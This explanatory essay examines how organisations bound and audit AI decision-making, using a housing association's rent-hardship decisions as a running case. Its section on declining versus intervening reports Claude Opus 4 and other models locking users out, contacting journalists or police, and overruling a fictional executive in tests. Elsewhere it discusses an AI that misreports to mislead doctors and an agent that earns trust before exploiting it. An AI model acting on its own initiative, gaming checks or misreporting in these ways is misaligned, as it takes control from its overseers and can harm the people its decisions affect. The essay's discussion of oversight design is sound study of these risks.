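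At the third level of the ExxonMobil scheme, an action needs a person's approval unless someone can undo it or limit its effects. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI that saves changes to a code archive, where engineers can restore the old version, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. Requiring approval for irreversible actions may restrict AI agents very little. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 percent of actions by AI agents using its models appeared to be irreversible ones, such as sending an email to a customer. But Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

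Decisions about people are harder to undo than they look. The association can reverse a refusal the next morning, but by then the tenant may have gone to a doorstep lender. It could hold every refusal for two days so that an officer can check it before the tenant hears. That would make the decision reversible, but the tenant would worry for two more days.

A boundary based on subject is easier to explain. The association might send every request that mentions domestic violence to a person, whatever its size, much as a pilot in Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions for some drugs but not others. But tenants often reveal domestic violence indirectly, and the subject does not always show how hard a case is. A tenant whose request involves a violent partner may need only two weeks and a new bank account.

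Limiting the number of people affected helps when the overseer cannot tell whether the AI is trustworthy. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, imagine a treatment known to help 40 percent of patients. The AI sees new information that splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and reports which patients will benefit. An honest AI might correctly report that only the smaller group will benefit. A hostile one could report that nobody in the smaller group will benefit and that two-thirds of the larger group will. Two-thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report matches the known total. Doctors would then treat everyone in the larger group, and none of them would benefit.

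The association could make a similar mistake if it checked only that the AI grants about as many requests as its officers used to, since the AI might be granting the wrong ones. Fudenberg and Liang conclude that the designer's only real control in such a case is the share of people the AI can affect. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1 percent, it can cause needless treatment of at most that 1 percent, but it can also do only a little good. An AI that decides a random 1,000 of the association's 10,000 requests can do a tenth as much harm or good as one that decides them all.

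The same limit separates individual decisions from policies. If the AI wrongly holds a gambling debt against one tenant, one household suffers, but the same misjudgment could affect hundreds if the AI may write guidance that every later decision follows.

### When people stop reading what they approve

A narrow zone gives assurance only if someone examines the cases outside it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how poorly that review can work. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, originally asked the user to approve each action. Users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

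An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and at one point swapped a routine request for an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after testers had answered 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

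In August 2026 Anthropic started making the checker the default. It lets ordinary actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic developed the product and also ran or commissioned the tests. People in the experiment risked nothing of their own, which may have made them less careful. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the checker still missed 11 percent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

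Users paid much more attention when the question mattered, rejecting 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. The association should therefore expect more careful review from an officer who sees five possible evictions a week than from one who approves 200 extensions. Widening the zone of discretion for small decisions can give the association more assurance about large ones.

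### Declining to take part and intervening

The boundary can also depend on the kind of act. Suppose a manager tells the AI to refuse requests from every tenant who has complained about repairs. The AI could decline to take part and leave the manager to decide those requests. Or it could intervene on its own initiative, by secretly granting the requests or by writing to a newspaper.

Declining an instruction leaves people in control. If the AI has misunderstood it, the manager can explain it or do the work another way. But a mistaken accusation could ruin her reputation before anyone checked it. The AI knows only what is in its files, and someone who wanted to hurt the manager could put a forged instruction among them.

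Both leading published specifications draw roughly this line. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", according to a passage the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it must not deliberately do poor work while pretending to do its best. OpenAI wants its models to warn people about a bad decision but not replace it with their own, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under the revised specification, the models also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act.

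Models do not always keep to this. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police in tests that involved serious wrongdoing and an instruction to take initiative. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* describes the angry reaction. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that models from several developers still sometimes intervened in simulations where they could have declined instead. In one scenario Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026). The researchers designed these situations to provoke trouble, so the results show that models can intervene but not how often they would in ordinary work.

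There is also pressure to give AI more discretion. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged her conversations with ChatGPT and suspended her account but reportedly did not tell the police. The law professor Anat Lior discussed the case in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* (The Conversation, 2026). OpenAI already knew about the conversations, so the case bears more directly on when a company must call the police than on whether its AI should be free to call them itself.

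Some researchers want AIs to report wrongdoing through channels that people have set up for that purpose. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI companies, argues that as AI takes over more of their research, employees may no longer know enough to notice misconduct. In one of its examples, an AI finds that someone has removed three safety tests. It investigates and files no report, because it learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones. The essay concedes that AIs may lack context and overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

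Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the association's 10,000 files contain evidence of misconduct by staff, and that the AI recognises 18 of them but also wrongly suspects misconduct in 1 percent of the rest. It would make about 118 reports, of which about 100 would be wrong. A trustee could read them all in a week or so and quietly drop the mistaken ones. If the AI sent them to the police instead, it would accuse innocent people about twice a week.

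In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make such reports manageable. The AI would first report to the organisation's own compliance office. If that failed, or the matter was urgent, it could report to an independent auditor or a regulator. A report would be protected only if it alleged real wrongdoing, was consistent with the evidence and used an authorised channel. For the association, the AI should report first to a trustee whom the manager does not supervise. Its zone of discretion would then include reporting to her but not writing to a newspaper.

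Slavkovik and colleagues limit this mechanism to wrongdoing by the organisation behind the AI and treat a user's secrets as a separate question of confidentiality. That distinction matters a great deal to a landlord, whose tenant might admit in a letter that a cousin is sleeping on her sofa against the terms of her lease. If tenants learned that the AI reported such things, they would stop writing candidly, and the AI would lose the details its local judgment depends on.

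If the AI may only decline or make authorised reports, the reporting channel will sometimes fail and harm will occur that the AI could have prevented by intervening. One argument for accepting this appears in a comment on *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The argument is that a model allowed to break the rules for a good enough reason can always offer one when caught, and some of the staff will believe it, whereas if no exceptions are allowed, everyone can agree that any violation means something has gone wrong.

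Declining can also do harm. If the AI declines to decide a tenant's request and nobody else takes it up, her deadline still passes, and she loses what she would have lost if the AI had refused the request. The association should suspend any action against her until a person has decided.

### Widening the zone as trust grows

Users tend to give AI agents wider permissions whether or not anyone has gathered evidence to justify it. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic later reported that by June 2026, 62 percent of users had either switched off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about a broad class of commands. Some had presumably learned from experience that the agent was reliable, while others were probably just tired of the questions.

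Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works for a programmer who sees the result within minutes. The association may not see the result of a bad extension for a year, so it needs a more deliberate way to decide when to give the AI more freedom.

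Good decisions inside the zone are weak evidence about decisions outside it. For example, an AI with a clean record on extensions of up to eight weeks may still decide badly on requests for twelve. The association can get direct evidence by having the AI recommend a decision on every request for a longer extension while officers continue to make the decisions. The AI would get the same instructions as for real decisions, and the officer would write her own recommendation before seeing the AI's. By the rule of three, the association would again need 150 defensible recommendations in a row to put an upper limit of one in fifty on the rate of indefensible ones. That would take six months if tenants make 300 such requests a year.

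The next step should be small, such as letting the AI decide a random half of the longer requests. Comparing the two halves would show whether tenants fare worse when nobody reviews the decision. The trial would also show whether the requests themselves change. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an agent with more options also meets new problems. Once tenants hear that twelve weeks are available without an interview, those who used to borrow from relatives may start to apply.

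The association should narrow the zone more quickly than it widens it, and should decide in advance what triggers a narrowing. It might return to the old limit whenever a random sample of 150 decisions contains two or more that staff cannot defend. This rule would narrow the zone 94 percent of the time if 3 percent of decisions were indefensible, and 17 percent of the time if only 0.5 percent were. The 17 percent rate of false alarms is tolerable because each one only gives officers some extra work until the next sample.

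Some events should reverse a step that widened the AI's discretion, without waiting for a sample of decisions. One unjustified refusal that left a family homeless would be enough. So would a new version of the model, which should go back to making recommendations until there is evidence about that version. In Claude Code, for example, the agent goes back to asking the user if the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Automatic triggers are useful because nobody has to admit a mistake before they take effect.

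Staged trust is vulnerable to an agent that behaves well at first to earn trust it can exploit later. Frankel mentions several economic models in which an agent with a hidden bias does this. Nothing suggests that the association's AI is planning to, but a record of small decisions could not rule it out. This is a reason to keep a few limits however good the record is, such as requiring a person to approve any eviction.

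### Does the AI know where its zone ends?

One objection is that recognising the limits of its discretion requires the AI to use the judgment the overseer doubts. If the AI must refer any refusal "likely to end in eviction", it has to predict which refusals those are. An AI that misreads a letter may also misread how serious the case is, and confidently decide one it should have referred.

There is evidence for this worry. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), by Mirsky, sets out levels of autonomy from zero to five. Level three differs from level two in that the AI can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the AI agents it tested at level two. They could send emails and manage files by themselves, but could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them. Anthropic's data are somewhat more encouraging, since Claude Code asked for clarification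 more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

The best reply is to rely on the AI as little as possible to recognize which cases fall outside its discretion. The payment software can block any extension of more than eight weeks unless an officer enters a password. It can also hold back any refusal where the tenant owes more than two months' rent or has already had a legal notice. These limits work even if the AI has no information about them, and they can use facts from the ledger, which a persuasive letter cannot change.

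Such facts only approximate what the association cares about. Suppose 250 refusals a year could lead to eviction, and the ledger rule holds back 290 refusals, including 240 of those. Officers would also read 50 refusals that could not lead to eviction, which they have time to do. The AI would have to recognise the ten that the rule missed, and if it noticed eight, no officer would read the other two. The objection still holds for those two, but without the ledger rule the AI would have to recognise all 250, and at the same rate it would miss 50.

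A separate checker can reduce the number further, as in Claude Code. The checker also uses judgment, but it answers a narrower question than the deciding AI, and the association can test it on old letters with known outcomes. The checker should be free to refer doubtful cases to officers, up to the number they can read carefully.

Even so, the letter from the tenant with the doorstep loan would probably not reach an officer, because nothing in the ledger looks alarming. A rule that referred every letter containing the word "loan" would send officers hundreds of letters about car loans, and would miss a tenant who wrote that she had borrowed from a man who comes round on Fridays. The AI could refer her letter only if it understood what that sentence means for her, and an AI that understood it could probably make the right decision itself.

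## Should an AI's limits be written as rules or as standards?

Once the association has decided where the AI's discretion should end, it can write the limit as a rule, such as "never grant more than eight weeks", or as a standard, such as "never grant more time than the tenant needs". Anyone can check whether the AI followed the rule by counting weeks. Checking the standard requires deciding what the tenant needs, and two careful officers may disagree about that.

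The rule gives more assurance, but only that the AI followed it. A tenant who needs ten weeks will get eight and may lose her home, even though the AI did exactly as it was told. The standard leaves room for local judgment, but it gives little assurance if different AI systems, or the same one on different days, interpret it differently.

### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic analysis of the choice, the law professor and economist Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do this before anyone acts, while a standard leaves it to a judge afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate situations in advance, and a standard takes more work to apply, because each judge has to investigate afresh.

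It follows that rules suit situations that are frequent and similar. Let *W* be the cost of writing an instruction and *a* the cost of applying it once, with *r* for the rule and *s* for the standard. The rule is cheaper overall if the number of cases, *n*, satisfies:

*n* > (*W*ᵣ − *W*ₛ) / (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ)

Suppose a detailed rule for school staff who go unpaid in August would take the association 60 hours to write, and a short standard would take 4. An officer needs 10 minutes to apply the rule and 30 to apply the standard. The rule takes 56 more hours to write but saves 20 minutes per case, so the association recovers the extra time after 168 cases. It should write the rule if 400 school workers apply every summer. A standard is better for tenants who mention a doorstep lender if there are only 20 of them a year and no two owe money on the same terms.

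An AI can apply either instruction in seconds, so the difference in staff time is now mostly in auditing. If staff audit 3 percent of the decisions and the rule saves them a third of an hour on each audit, it saves only a hundredth of an hour per decision. It then takes 5,600 cases to make up the 56 hours, and few types of hardship request are that common. On these figures, a landlord that moves from officers to an AI should replace many of its rules with standards.

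Kaplow also counted the burden an instruction places on the people who live under it. Under a rule, the school cook can read in July that she will have until September to pay, but under a standard she has to guess, and she may borrow money over the summer as a result. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett suggested a solution in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They expected lawmakers to state broad aims and machines to turn those aims into a specific instruction for each person before she acts. The association could do something similar by letting tenants ask the AI in advance what it would decide, but a tenant's adviser could then submit one draft letter after another until the answer improved.

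AI also makes rules easier to write. It could read several years of old letters and draft a policy with 200 clauses in an afternoon, although the policy would cover only the kinds of facts that had already come up. Kaplow's comparison assumes that people apply both the rule and the standard correctly. If the AI might make mistakes, a rule has an advantage that his comparison leaves out, because payment software can enforce a numerical limit.

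### Where the rules run out

No set of rules covers every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly excludes cars but leaves it unclear whether roller skates are allowed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares judges with AI models and quotes two reasons Hart gave why lawmakers can't avoid such gaps. They don't know all the facts the future will bring, and they haven't settled what they want in situations they never imagined. In Hart's view, a judge who reaches a gap has discretion and must balance competing interests.

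Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, replied that judges are still bound by principles when the rules don't settle a case. A rule either settles a case or doesn't, while a judge has to weigh principles against each other. Dworkin's favourite example was a New York case from 1889 in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him profit from his crime.

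The disagreement affects how the association should audit. Suppose its policy doesn't mention doorstep loans, and the AI grants the tenant's request for eight weeks' grace followed by £40 instalments. On Hart's view, the policy left the choice open, so an auditor who would have chosen differently can object only if the AI chose unreasonably. On Dworkin's view, the decision can be wrong even though it broke no clause, if it doesn't serve the policy's purpose of keeping tenants housed and out of worse debt. An association that leans towards Dworkin should write its purposes down, since the AI and the auditor may otherwise assume different ones.

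### The mixture in OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers face the same choice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised on 29 October 2026, contains both rules and standards. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation. It organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed rules about style.

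OpenAI's five core values are standards, and OpenAI has kept firm boundaries around them, along with the chain of command that ranks its own instructions above those of developers and users. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the remaining rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz adds that users can override some principles only by saying so explicitly, while weaker guidelines stop applying when the context implies that the user wants something else.

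How precise an instruction is and how strictly it binds the AI are separate choices. The association could make "eight weeks" either an absolute limit or a default that the AI uses unless it finds a good reason not to.

The revised Spec also covers how to read instructions, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows only the literal wording of its instructions fails in cases nobody anticipated, where its abilities are most useful. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, a model can tell a user that she may regret sending an angry email, but it can't treat its prediction that she would change her mind as her decision.

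This would be a good way to treat the tenant with the doorstep loan. A literal AI would grant the eight weeks and £40 instalments she asked for. One that privately decided what she wanted might give her £15 instalments and book an appointment with a debt adviser without asking. An AI following OpenAI's approach would write back that £40 a week might be hard to manage alongside the loan, offer her £15, and let her choose. The AI still uses its judgment about her letter, and she gets a chance to correct it.

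Mowshowitz considers the new Spec a solid document, much like the old one in substance. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have "overdetermined" answers, meaning several considerations point the same way. Such examples don't show a model what to do when values conflict. If the association illustrated "be fair to tenants in hardship" with a tenant whose child has just died, the AI would learn nothing about closer cases, such as a gambling debt and a vet's bill of the same size.

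Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Developers also have little outside advice on how to write such documents. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the first independent guidance and lists eight open problems.

### Do AI systems read a principle the same way?

In an early experiment, GPT-4, a model from 2023, controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go down to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The model made both decisions under the same law, but weighed the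 two kinds of harm differently each time.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how often models disagree about what a principle requires. They turned each of 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into a demand, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models from 2024 and early 2025, much weaker than today's, then judged whether the AI's responses in real conversations complied. The models judged all 56 principles on 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed on 5,000.

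The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same verdict and rises as the verdicts become more evenly split. If *p*ᵢ is the share of judges who give verdict *i*, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

When three models find that a response complies and two find that it doesn't, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4:

*H* = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 ≈ 0.97

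An even split between two verdicts would score 1, so a 3–2 split scores close to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. A 4–1 split scores 0.72.

On 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. On two, the rate of dissent exceeded 85 percent. One of these required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire only for humanity's benefit.

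These figures sound worse than they are, because a single dissenter among the five models counts as disagreement. If each model strayed from a shared reading in 13 percent of conversations, independently of the others, at least one would dissent about half the time. Some of the disagreement probably came from how the researchers phrased the demands. Anthropic had written the principles for choosing the better of two responses. A model could reasonably answer either way when asked whether a pancake recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality.

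He and his colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell every model how to interpret the principles. They wrote twelve instructions based on the methods courts use to interpret statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the wording or reading broadly for the purpose. On the five most disputed principles, disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no such instruction. But an instruction that reduced disagreement on one principle didn't always do so on another.

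The second remedy was to redraft the principles. The researchers gave a single model each of the twelve reading instructions in turn, as if it were twelve judges. Another model rewrote five principles until the twelve readings converged. For example, "must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone torture". Average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

That change shows how a principle can become clearer by requiring less. A pancake recipe doesn't promote torture, so it complies under all twelve readings. But a response that described torture with complete indifference might also comply, though it would have failed the original. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Still, He and colleagues caution that more consistent judgments may not match what a principle's writer intended.

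Entropy measures only consistency. It would be zero if five models refused every tenant in the association's files. To find out whether the verdicts are correct, somebody has to compare them with the instruction's purpose.

### Disagreements that no redrafting has settled

The people and systems that train a model also have to interpret principles. In a common training method, an annotator picks the better of two responses, and the model learns from many thousands of these choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that this leaves much to the annotator's judgment. Suppose someone who is tired and can't concentrate asks for health advice. One annotator might prefer the most accurate response, another the one that sends her to a doctor, and a third the one that calms her down. All three follow a reasonable principle, but the data record only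 which response each annotator picked.

Buyl and colleagues examined two widely used datasets of human choices about safety. They distinguished cases where the principles conflict, so the annotator has to use discretion, from cases where the principles agree on one response but the annotator picks the other. They call the second kind arbitrary and found that it was frequent. Some of these choices may have had good reasons that the list of principles left out, but nobody recorded those reasons.

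They also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, ranked principles quite differently from the human annotators. The researchers trained a model to predict human choices, and it could copy the annotators' priorities closely, but those priorities didn't reliably carry over to a language model trained with its help. A developer could therefore settle on a set of principles, choose annotators who share its reading of them, and still produce a model that weighs them differently.

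Detailed guidance reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. In the stress test by Zhang and colleagues, the AI judges, all 2025 models, often read OpenAI's Model Spec differently. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48 percent of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each objected to about 36 percent. o3 and Gemini agreed most often, 77 percent of the time. Two judges objecting at random at the same rates would have agreed about 54 percent of the time.

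In one dispute, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied a detailed one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude objected that deliberately leaving out established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. One more sentence in the Spec could have settled this in advance, but only if someone had thought of home schooling when writing it.

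Agreement could also hide differences in how helpful the responses were. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon from household items, all five OpenAI models refused, and the judges passed every response. Some of the models also suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself, but the Spec didn't distinguish these responses from bare refusals. The association might similarly find that every decision complies with "treat tenants with respect", including some that don't help the tenant.

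Newer models follow the Spec more closely, at least on simple questions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest, on 87 percent. The tests came before the October revision and used everyday requests, not ones designed to make values conflict. The older models scored lower partly because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained them.

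Guo and Wolfe found that the AI grading the answers was more accurate when it had a scoring guide for each question as well as the whole Spec, which in theory should have been enough on its own. In one prompt, the developer told the model to answer only ever with a single haiku, and a user then asked for three to choose from. The guide made clear that anything other than one haiku would break the developer's instruction. Without the guide, a grader might have thought it more helpful to give the user three.

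The association could use disagreement between models to improve its instructions. Suppose five models apply a draft standard to 200 old letters, and they agree on 160, split 4–1 on 25 and split 3–2 on 15. The average entropy is about 0.16, but staff would learn more from reading the 40 disputed letters, because they can see which words in the standard to clarify. As with an AI auditor, staff should also read some of the undisputed letters, since every model may have taken "temporary loss of income" to exclude seasonal work.

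### An AI judge that always follows the law

One study compares AI with judges, who interpret standards for a living. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges to decide an invented case about a car accident. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case materials to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the second half of 2025.

In the experiment, judges had to decide which state's law applied to a case in which a woman was seriously injured while her friend was driving. A court had valued her suffering at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Some judges received a rule: use the law of the state where the accident happened. Others received a standard: use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both friends lived. The researchers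 also varied where the accident happened and which friend seemed more sympathetic.

The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, also scored 100 percent. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party.

Older models did less well, and GPT-4.1's scores show that a model can be consistent without being correct. It followed the law half the time, in every case under the standard and in none under the rule. It seems to have applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the instruction. An overseer who tested it only on the standard would have given it a perfect score.

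GPT-5's own score also needs careful interpretation, because Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer. The legal materials allowed a judge to weigh several connections. One judge who chose Kansas noted that the friends had rented the car there, the accident had happened there, and the woman had been treated there. If that reading is fair, the judge made no mistake, and GPT-5 simply picked the same permissible answer every time. Its 200 runs also aren't equivalent to 200 judges, because repeated runs of one model are more like asking one person the same question again and again.

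The judges also seem to have been reluctant to cap the injured woman's damages. They applied the cap less often than the law required, by 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the standard allowed the judges to do what they thought was just, or perhaps even required it. The numbers are small, and the rule and the standard pointed to different states, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But if the suggestion is right, the standard served its purpose, and a scoring system that counted each departure as an error would have penalised the judges for following it.

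A tenant might therefore be better off with an AI or with a human officer, depending on the policy. If the policy is good, an AI that reads it as GPT-5 read the law will keep her outcome from depending on which officer she gets. If the policy has a flaw that a decent officer would quietly work around, the AI may apply the flaw to everybody. The association can't assume that writing "use your judgment" will prevent this, because GPT-5 was given a standard and treated it like a rule.

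### When binding guidelines became advisory

American federal courts kept their sentencing guidelines but changed how strongly those guidelines bind judges. Until 1987, judges chose sentences within very wide limits. After that, they had to use a table that gave a range in months based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the binding system violated the right to trial by jury, because it made longer sentences depend on facts that no jury had found. The guidelines became advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range but could choose a sentence outside it.

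Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare judges in the same courthouse without worrying that some get worse offenders. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) estimated that two typical judges' average sentences differed by 17 percent before the guidelines and by 11 percent in the guidelines' first years.

Disparity between judges grew again after *Booker*. Crystal Yang studied almost 400,000 defendants in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014) and found that differences between judges had doubled. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added about three months to a sentence before *Booker*, and about six after later rulings confirmed judges' freedom. Ryan Scott's *Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity After Booker* (2010) found that in Boston, in cases without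 a mandatory minimum, the three most lenient judges came to give average sentences of about 25 months or less, while the two most severe averaged 51 months or more.

Judges under binding guidelines were more consistent, but that didn't make their sentences right. The guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could give a lower sentence because they disagreed with this ratio, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1. Some of the new differences between judges therefore arose because only some of them had begun to correct a bad rule. Yang's measure can't separate these differences from those that arose because some judges were simply harsher than others.

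Binding the judges still left prosecutors with discretion. They decided which charges to bring, and some charges carried a mandatory minimum sentence. Yang found that their choices were an important source of the remaining disparities. If the association gave its AI strict rules for "temporary" and "lasting" loss of income, whoever classified each tenant's loss would have much of the power that the rules had taken from the AI.

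A more recent comparison comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The county used to set cash bail by a fixed schedule, so people accused of minor offences stayed in jail before trial if they were poor. The schedule was consistent, but a court settlement ended it in 2019. Magistrates now have more discretion in the more serious of these cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates. Each magistrate treated similar cases alike 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates treated similar cases alike only about 55 percent of the time.

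Most of the magistrates seem to have turned the standard into a rule of their own. After setting aside the cases that no simple formula could explain, the researchers could predict at least 85 percent of the decisions of 17 magistrates with a short series of questions about such things as age and earlier warrants. But the questions differed between magistrates. Two magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases where the accused was 24 or younger.

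The researchers read a sample of the cases that didn't fit, and every one involved an error in the records, charges in another county, or some detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. The standard was meant to let magistrates consider such details.

If one AI decided every request, it would avoid the kind of inconsistency that grew after *Booker*, which weakens the main argument for strict rules. But the AI may develop a private rule, as the magistrates did, and apply it to everyone. The association could look for one in the same way, by checking how many of the AI's decisions can be predicted from a few facts on the form. If those facts predict 98 percent of its decisions, the AI is probably making little use of the letters.

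Differences between judges could also return if the supplier replaces the model in April, because tenants who write in March and May will then have different judges. An eight-week limit would mean the same under both models, but the meaning of a loosely worded standard could change. The disagreement that He and colleagues found between models suggests how large that change could be, although the newest models may differ less.

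### Teaching by example

Courts can make a standard more definite without writing all the rules in advance. They follow precedents, which are earlier decisions in similar cases. Caputo points out that a precedent can work both as a rule and as an example. A later judge can take a general statement from it or compare its facts with those of the new case. The precedent also binds her to some extent, even if she would have decided the first case differently.

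Kaplow's analysis suggests that precedents save effort because each one specifies part of a rule, but only for situations that have actually come up. The association's staff already examine 300 decisions a year in their audit. They could keep the most instructive as precedents, recording the facts, the decision and the reason for each, and have the AI consult the closest ones before it decides.

The first precedent might be the tenant with the doorstep loan. Staff would record that she got instalments of £15 because she would have borrowed again to pay £40. If another tenant writes that he owes money to a man who comes round on Fridays, an AI that compares his letter with the precedent is more likely than a keyword rule to detect the similarity.

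The AI also has to work out how far the precedent reaches. Suppose a third tenant paid her last instalment with money from her sister, who charges no interest. The precedent covers her if it means that anyone who borrows to pay rent should get smaller instalments, but not if it means that the association shouldn't push tenants towards dangerous lenders. Caputo warns that a precedent's rule is harder to separate from its facts than it looks. Staff could settle the point by adding the sister's case as a second precedent, with the opposite result. A pair like that gives the AI more guidance than two easy cases would, and Mowshowitz found such guidance missing from OpenAI's new examples.

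Models do seem to follow precedents, perhaps too readily. In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. Half the time the papers included a precedent for upholding the conviction, and half the time one for overturning it. Both precedents were real decisions of the same international court. The judges gave the precedent little weight and tended to favour a defendant who had shown remorse. GPT-4o ignored the remorse and followed the precedent, much as law students had done in the same experiment.

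GPT-4o followed whichever precedent it had, even though the two contradicted each other on the point that mattered and at least one must have misstated the law. A housing officer who found a precedent absurd might mention it to her manager. If the association's AI behaves like GPT-4o, it will repeat a badly chosen precedent in every similar case, and the consistency will make its decisions look good.

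The association should therefore test a precedent before using it. It could run a few hundred old letters through the AI with and without the precedent, and have staff read every decision that changes. If adding a precedent about doorstep loans also cut the instalments of thirty tenants who were comfortably paying off a car, staff would know that the precedent's reason needed rewording.

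## What do appeals add, and whom do they miss?

In an audit, staff have to guess which of 10,000 letters deserve a second look. An appeal leaves that choice to the tenant, who knows whether the AI overlooked her September pay and has a strong reason to say so. The AI still decides every case first and can weigh anything it finds in the letter, so appeals do little to limit its judgment about individual cases. How much assurance appeals give depends on which tenants file them.

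### Why the loser should choose the case

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell 1995) gives the standard economic account of appeals. People who lose a case often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If they can appeal, a higher tribunal has to review only the cases they bring, which can cost less than making every first decision more careful.

This works only under a condition that Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states in a line. Let *R*₁ be what an appeal is worth to the loser if the decision was wrong, *R*₀ what it is worth if the decision was right, and *c* what appealing costs her. People appeal when there was an error, and only then, if:

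*R*₁ > *c* > *R*₀

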